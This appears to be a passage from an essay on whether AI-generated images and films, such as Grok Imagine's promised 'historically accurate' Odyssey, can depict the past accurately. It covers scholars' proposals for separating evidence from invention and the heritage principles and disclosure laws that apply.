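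The column is better evidence of how one person who knew the mall reacted than of any inaccuracy in the image. Yeoh doesn't name a sign or a window that differs from the real building, and she calls the copy "identical in every detail". Some of what she misses in AI pictures of a former McDonald's, such as the camaraderie among students who crammed for exams there, wouldn't appear in an ordinary photograph either.

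Her point about new pixels applies even more strongly to colour. A black-and-white photograph records how light or dark a wall was but not whether it was green or blue, so any colour the software adds is a guess. Qin already does the research that would support or correct such guesses. If he published his notes beside each picture, viewers could see which colours came from a relative's memory and which came from the software.

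### An *Odyssey* promoted as historically accurate

In 2026, Elon Musk repeatedly attacked Christopher Nolan's film of Homer's *Odyssey*, particularly for casting Lupita Nyong'o, who is Black, as Helen of Troy and her sister Clytemnestra. On 4 June, Musk posted a 40-second trailer for the *Iliad* with an all-white cast. The trailer, made with Grok Imagine, his company's image and video generator, drew more than 18.4 million views, according to Greek Reporter (2026). The view count doesn't measure how many viewers took the trailer as a guide to ancient Greece.

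In July, Musk promised that by the end of the year Grok Imagine would make a full-length *Odyssey* film that was "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer", as quoted in RedShark News. Digital Camera World's *Elon Musk claims Grok AI will make "historically accurate" Odyssey film* pointed out that Odysseus seemed to be wearing foam earplugs in the footage Musk linked to. This would be both anachronistic and unfaithful to Homer, because in the poem Odysseus plugs his crew's ears with beeswax but leaves his own open so that he can hear the Sirens.

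Musk also offered $100,000 in a contest for a "historically accurate" version of the *Odyssey*. Prada (2026), in *The Winning Film of the 'Historically Accurate' Odyssey Contest*, was unimpressed by the winner. On 23 October, Grok Imagine's account on X released the seven-minute first episode of its own series. The director Dev Walker and the AI production company Wonder Studios worked on it.

According to *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan's film* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), viewers mocked the AI film's plastic-looking characters, abrupt cuts and modern English dialogue, though some thought it was a promising step for AI video. Neither Wonder Studios nor SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok Imagine, responded to Fortune's request for comment.

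Most of these complaints are about quality rather than accuracy. Smoother cuts wouldn't make the film more accurate, and the characters in Nolan's film speak English too. It is more useful to ask what the film was supposed to be accurate about. The Spectator Australia's *Ancient and modern* (2026) notes that the city identified as Homer's Troy burned down around 1200 BC, but that no evidence shows Greeks attacked it. The classicist Jackie Murray makes a similar point in University at Buffalo's *Nolan’s Odyssey is not historically accurate, but neither was Homer’s*, describing the poem's world as one of demigods, monsters and witches.

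The two halves of Musk's promise conflict, because a film that is true to Homer needs a Cyclops and so can't be historically accurate. Homer calls Helen "white-armed", a stock description of women and goddesses, so a critic could say that Nolan's casting of her departs from the poem. But it can't depart from the historical record, because there is no evidence that Helen existed.

### Why a complete film has to invent

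The archaeologist Stephan Blum and the art historian Michael La Corte responded in November 2026 with an article in The Conversation, *AI won't ever make a historically accurate film*. According to Arkeofili's *Yapay Zeka, Tarihsel Olarak Doğru Bir Film Yapabilir mi?* (2026), they argue that the promise of accuracy had failed before the software generated any frames. They chose not to review the episode itself.

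Only a small part of the past survives in the ground, and archaeologists have dug up only some of that. The storeroom at Troy holds boxes of spindle whorls and loom weights, which people used to make cloth, but the cloth itself has rotted away. Researchers can hypothesize about what the clothes looked like, but several hypotheses may fit the same finds.

A film has to show clothes, so the generator must give every pixel of a cloak a colour. It often fills the gaps with what it has learned from film sets, games and paintings. The viewer then sees a finished, dyed cloak even when researchers know its fibre but not its colour.

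More data wouldn't solve this. Blum and La Corte imagine giving Grok Imagine everything the Troy Project has, including 150 years of excavation results, thousands of plans, drawings and photographs, and the catalogue of small finds. None of it records the colour of the cloak, so the generator would still have to invent one.

This argument rules out an accurate, complete film about Bronze Age Troy only if "accurate" means that every visible detail rests on evidence. If it means only that nothing in the film contradicts the evidence, an accurate film is possible in principle. Such a film could show the cloak in any colour that dyers could produce at the time, but it could not include the foam earplugs.

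Even under the weaker meaning, the film would almost certainly get some details wrong, and no viewer could tell which. Suppose a scene contains ten details that the evidence leaves open, and an expert's best guess about each has a 70% chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%.

This applies just as much to a film with human costume designers. People filled such gaps badly long before AI. Sapiens describes archaeologist Stephanie Moser's review of 550 reconstructions of human evolution, in which only males hunted, made tools and art, or performed rituals. Diane Gifford-Gonzalez reviewed 231 depictions of prehistoric males and found none touching a child, a woman or an older person.

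An illustrator drawing a Trojan's cloak has to decide how it fastens, and may discover that nobody knows, while someone who asks an AI for "a Trojan in a cloak" may never consider the fastening. In Stuff (2025), an archaeologist argued that drawing helps researchers understand remains and think of new questions, and that they lose this benefit if they leave the drawing to AI.

The gaps are also smaller for some subjects than for others. Georgia Tech's *New AI Models Could Create More Accurate Visualizations of Classical Architecture* presents models meant to help archaeologists analyse temples, theatres and houses. Greek temples follow fairly regular rules, so archaeologists can infer a lot about the missing blocks from a few surviving ones, but they can infer much less about a cloak from a loom weight. Specialised models could therefore make the temple in the background of a film more accurate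 without improving the clothes of the people in front of it.

### Showing several versions

Blum and La Corte largely agree that AI could show gaps in the evidence instead of hiding them. According to Múlt-kor's *A mesterséges intelligencia sosem fog pontos történelmi filmet készíteni* (2026), they want software for archaeology to present several possible reconstructions side by side, with documented facts clearly separated from assumptions. For example, if only a few metal fragments of a Trojan suit of armour survive, viewers should see more than one version of the armour. They also see promise in using AI to search excavation reports for patterns, such as how a style of pottery spread.

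Li Yang, dean of the School of Arts at Peking University, made a similar proposal in the newspaper Guangming Daily a few weeks earlier. Li (2026), in *人工智能可以为文化遗产赋予新生命* ("AI can give cultural heritage new life"), suggests that heritage images should have three layers:

1. Historical information that rests on physical remains or documents.
2. Reasonable inferences and hypotheses from scholars.
3. Imaginative content that AI generates for artistic purposes.

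The layers can be connected, but viewers must be able to tell them apart. Li wants every generated image to come with an explanation of which parts come from original remains, which from expert judgement and which from an algorithm. Its makers should also keep the chain of evidence and a record of how they generated it. These demands resemble the London Charter's rules on paradata, but the algorithmic layer is new, and it makes invention legitimate as long as the makers label it.

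Li is more optimistic about generators than Blum and La Corte. When only the foundations of a building survive, there may be several plausible versions of its roof, paintwork and interior. Most such hypotheses used to stay in texts and drawings because pictures were expensive to produce. A generator can turn each one into an image that people can compare and discuss, a use Li calls an "archaeology of possibility".

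This is a good answer for a museum display, but it is harder to carry out than it sounds because the layers don't correspond to separate parts of a picture. In the Trojan cloak, the fibre belongs to the first layer, while the cut might belong to the second and the colour to the third, yet all three are in the same pixels. Shading the cloak as uncertain would wrongly cast doubt on the fibre. A short list of properties beside the picture would be more precise, but fewer people would read it.

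The number of possible versions also grows quickly. Three roofs, four colour schemes and two interiors make 24 versions of the same building. A museum can show only a few of them, and its choice can make one hypothesis look more credible than another.

Using random seeds to produce the versions would be worse. Guidance pulls images towards the most typical form, so a user who tries three seeds may get three similar roofs. Visitors could then conclude that scholars are nearly certain about the roof. Specialists should therefore pick the hypotheses first, including those a generator rarely draws, and write a separate prompt for each.

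This approach wouldn't work well for a feature film either. A director could stop the story to show three cloaks, or release three versions of each scene, but neither would be much like the seamless epic that Musk promised. A more realistic option would be to drop the claim of accuracy and publish notes on which costumes and buildings are supported by evidence. The notes would help curious viewers, but they wouldn't be attached to reposted clips. Experiments on "AI" labels don't show whether ordinary viewers would understand or remember these more detailed notes.

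### What heritage bodies ask for

International bodies have mostly responded with broader principles. UNESCO's independent expert group on AI and culture (CULTAI) warns that AI is developing faster than cultural institutions and national regulation can adapt. According to Múlt-kor's *Új UNESCO-jelentés elemzi a mesterséges intelligencia kulturális hatásait* (2026), the group's report says AI contributes to cultural homogenisation because its training data reflect dominant Western narratives. The report calls for "epistemic justice", which includes preventing others from using technology to appropriate the intellectual work of marginalised cultures.

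Some benchmark results support the claim about homogenisation. For example, models produced American-looking images when a prompt named no country. The report's own example, that Midjourney underrepresented women and minorities compared with American employment data, is less relevant to heritage.

The report also welcomes some digital restorations, including those of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* and three works by Gustav Klimt that were lost in the Second World War. Researchers in PERCEIVE, an EU-funded project with twelve European museums, worked on the faded colours of *The Scream*, and a similar technique was used to recreate the Klimts. Conservators can check the Munch restoration by analysing the pigments in the surviving painting, but the Klimts survive mainly in black-and-white photographs, so most of their colours are inferred. The results may look equally finished on a screen, so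 a museum should explain this difference.

Nearly 500 people from museums, universities and companies discussed AI at a conservation conference in Urumqi, China, in October 2026. Wang Xudong, the director of Beijing's Palace Museum, said that AI changes how conservators understand and protect heritage but not the principles of authenticity, integrity and minimal intervention, as Múlt-kor's *Mesterséges intelligencia forradalmasíthatja a kínai műemlékvédelmet* (2026) reports. An official from the national heritage administration said that AI could turn scattered records into usable data. China plans to fund basic research on AI in conservation until 2030, and its priorities include handling data according to strict ethical guidelines.

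Wang's principles are sound, but conservators developed them for physical objects. Minimal intervention means that a restorer should not repaint a damaged screen. Generating an image of the screen doesn't alter it, so a designer could invent the whole pattern without breaking that rule. Authenticity is more useful here, but museum staff would still have to work out what to write beside the image.

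None of these statements is binding. The expert report advises governments, Wang was giving a speech, and Li's layers are one scholar's proposal. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has its member states' backing but creates no legal duty. Its 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions binds the countries that have joined it, but it deals with cultural policy and sets no standard for individual images. The London Charter and the Seville Principles come closest to such a standard, but both are voluntary.

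The binding rules on disclosure come from general AI law. Since September 2025, China has required AI services and online platforms to label AI-generated content. The EU's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, with lighter duties for obviously artistic or fictional works. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It is unclear whether a mall that closed in 2008 or a city that burned down in the Bronze Age counts as "existing".

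These laws require people to say that AI made or altered an image, while the charters deal with the evidence behind the image. A video of a Trojan in a red cloak could carry an "AI-generated" label that meets the law, and viewers would still not know that the spindle whorls are real and the cloak's colour is a guess.
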